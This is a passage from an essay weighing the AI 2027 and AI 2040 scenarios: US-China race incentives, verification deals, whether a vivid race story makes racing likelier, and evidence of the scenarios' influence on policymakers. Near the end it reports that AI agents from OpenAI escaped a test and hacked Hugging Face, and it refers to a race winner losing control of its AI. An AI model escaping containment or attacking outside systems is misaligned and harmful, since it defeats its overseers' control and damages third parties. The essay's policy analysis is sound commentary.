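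The scores are also open to dispute. As Davidson points out, if AI is already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, a faster race can't make things much worse, so the −4 should be close to zero. If the risk is only 10 percent, the score could be far below −4.

A government doesn't have to choose between these policies. It could build the defences and develop verification technology now, then negotiate a deal if AI became dangerous enough. Buterin suggests that both sides agree in advance on what would count as dangerous enough, such as unemployment above 25 percent. Zvi likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, because people have ignored most earlier warning signs for AI. Unemployment might also rise too late to serve as a warning, since AI companies are automating their own research before most other jobs.

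### When leaders don't follow their incentives

A reader of the team's essay objected that checking whether actors are following their incentives makes little sense when President Trump's tariffs and export controls seem to depend on his moods. If Xi Jinping mocked Trump on television for being timid about AI, neither country's interests would change, but American policy might.

Kokotajlo replied in the comments published by the AI Futures Project that he doesn't claim the world is in equilibrium. He uses the check to find plans that work only if somebody acts against their own interests. Such a plan might still be good if its author can explain why that person will probably do so.

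This is a fair defence of the check, but a writer should also test the opposite case, in which a plan works only if everyone stays sensible. They could have each leader do one rash thing and see whether the plan survives. This plan becomes more vulnerable to bad leaders the longer it lasts. If an American president, angry about an insult, expelled the Chinese inspectors for a month in 2030, China could wait for him to calm down, because an intelligence explosion would take about a year. In 2033, it might take only two weeks, so China would have to decide almost immediately whether to destroy the American datacentres.

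### Can a story cause the race it describes?

Some critics worry that a vivid story about a race between the United States and China makes such a race more likely. Suppose, for example, that a government values both countries holding back at 4, racing at 3 whatever the other country does, and holding back while the other races at 0. Holding back is then the better choice only if the chance that the other country will race is below 25 percent. An official who put that chance at 20 percent would hold back, but would race if a convincing story raised the estimate to 50 percent. Officials in the other country might read the same story and reach the same conclusion.

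But AI 2027 also warns that the winner may lose control of its AI. If that persuades the official that racing is worth only 1, holding back is better as long as the other country's chance of racing is below 75 percent. The same story could therefore lead readers to favor either racing or holding back, depending on whether they remember the race or how it ended.

The AI Futures Project denies that it wanted AI 2027 to be a self-fulfilling prophecy and says it hopes the events won't happen. That is surely sincere, but the story could still make them more likely. Ngo has argued that the team reinforces a harmful idea by writing so much about a race with China, and that it should instead stress that nobody would win. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Ngo may be right. The team wrote about a race because policymakers in Washington already think that way, and Zvi believes those policymakers would have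 dismissed a story in which the US and China trusted each other.

Partly in response to such criticism, Kokotajlo now regrets that almost nothing important happens in AI 2040 until the deal with China. He thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. Chinese companies depend heavily on American advances, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too.

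### Evidence of influence

There is better evidence that people read these scenarios than that they act on them. Vice President Vance has said he read AI 2027, but nothing seems to link it to any particular decision he made. The team says reaching powerful people is perhaps its third priority, after getting its ideas right and explaining them clearly to a wide audience. One commenter in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that the new scenario would persuade policymakers at all, because much of it would seem too strange to them.

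Most people will also know Plan A only from summaries. Axios described it as a proposal to "slow everything down", though the economy in the scenario nearly doubles every year. Ngo had advised the team to remove the dates that come after the deal, because he expected readers to fixate on 2040. Zvi thought critics would then have complained about the lack of dates.

After the team published AI 2040, about 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition to give governments the ability to slow AI development and coordinate this internationally. Kokotajlo says OpenAI and Anthropic broadly endorsed it. He found this encouraging, but other events could explain this support. In July 2026, the month the scenario appeared, the public learned that AI agents from OpenAI had escaped a test and hacked the company Hugging Face. After that incident, Kokotajlo raised his estimate of the probability of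 Plan A from 15 to 18 percent and lowered his estimate for Plan D, the all-out race, from 30 to 20 percent.

Researchers could measure a story's effect more directly by giving it to a random half of a group of government staff and giving the rest a plain summary of the same policy. They should then ask both groups how likely China is to race and how dangerous it would be for the United States to win the race. If the story raised both estimates, the two effects might offset each other and leave its readers no more willing to race than before.
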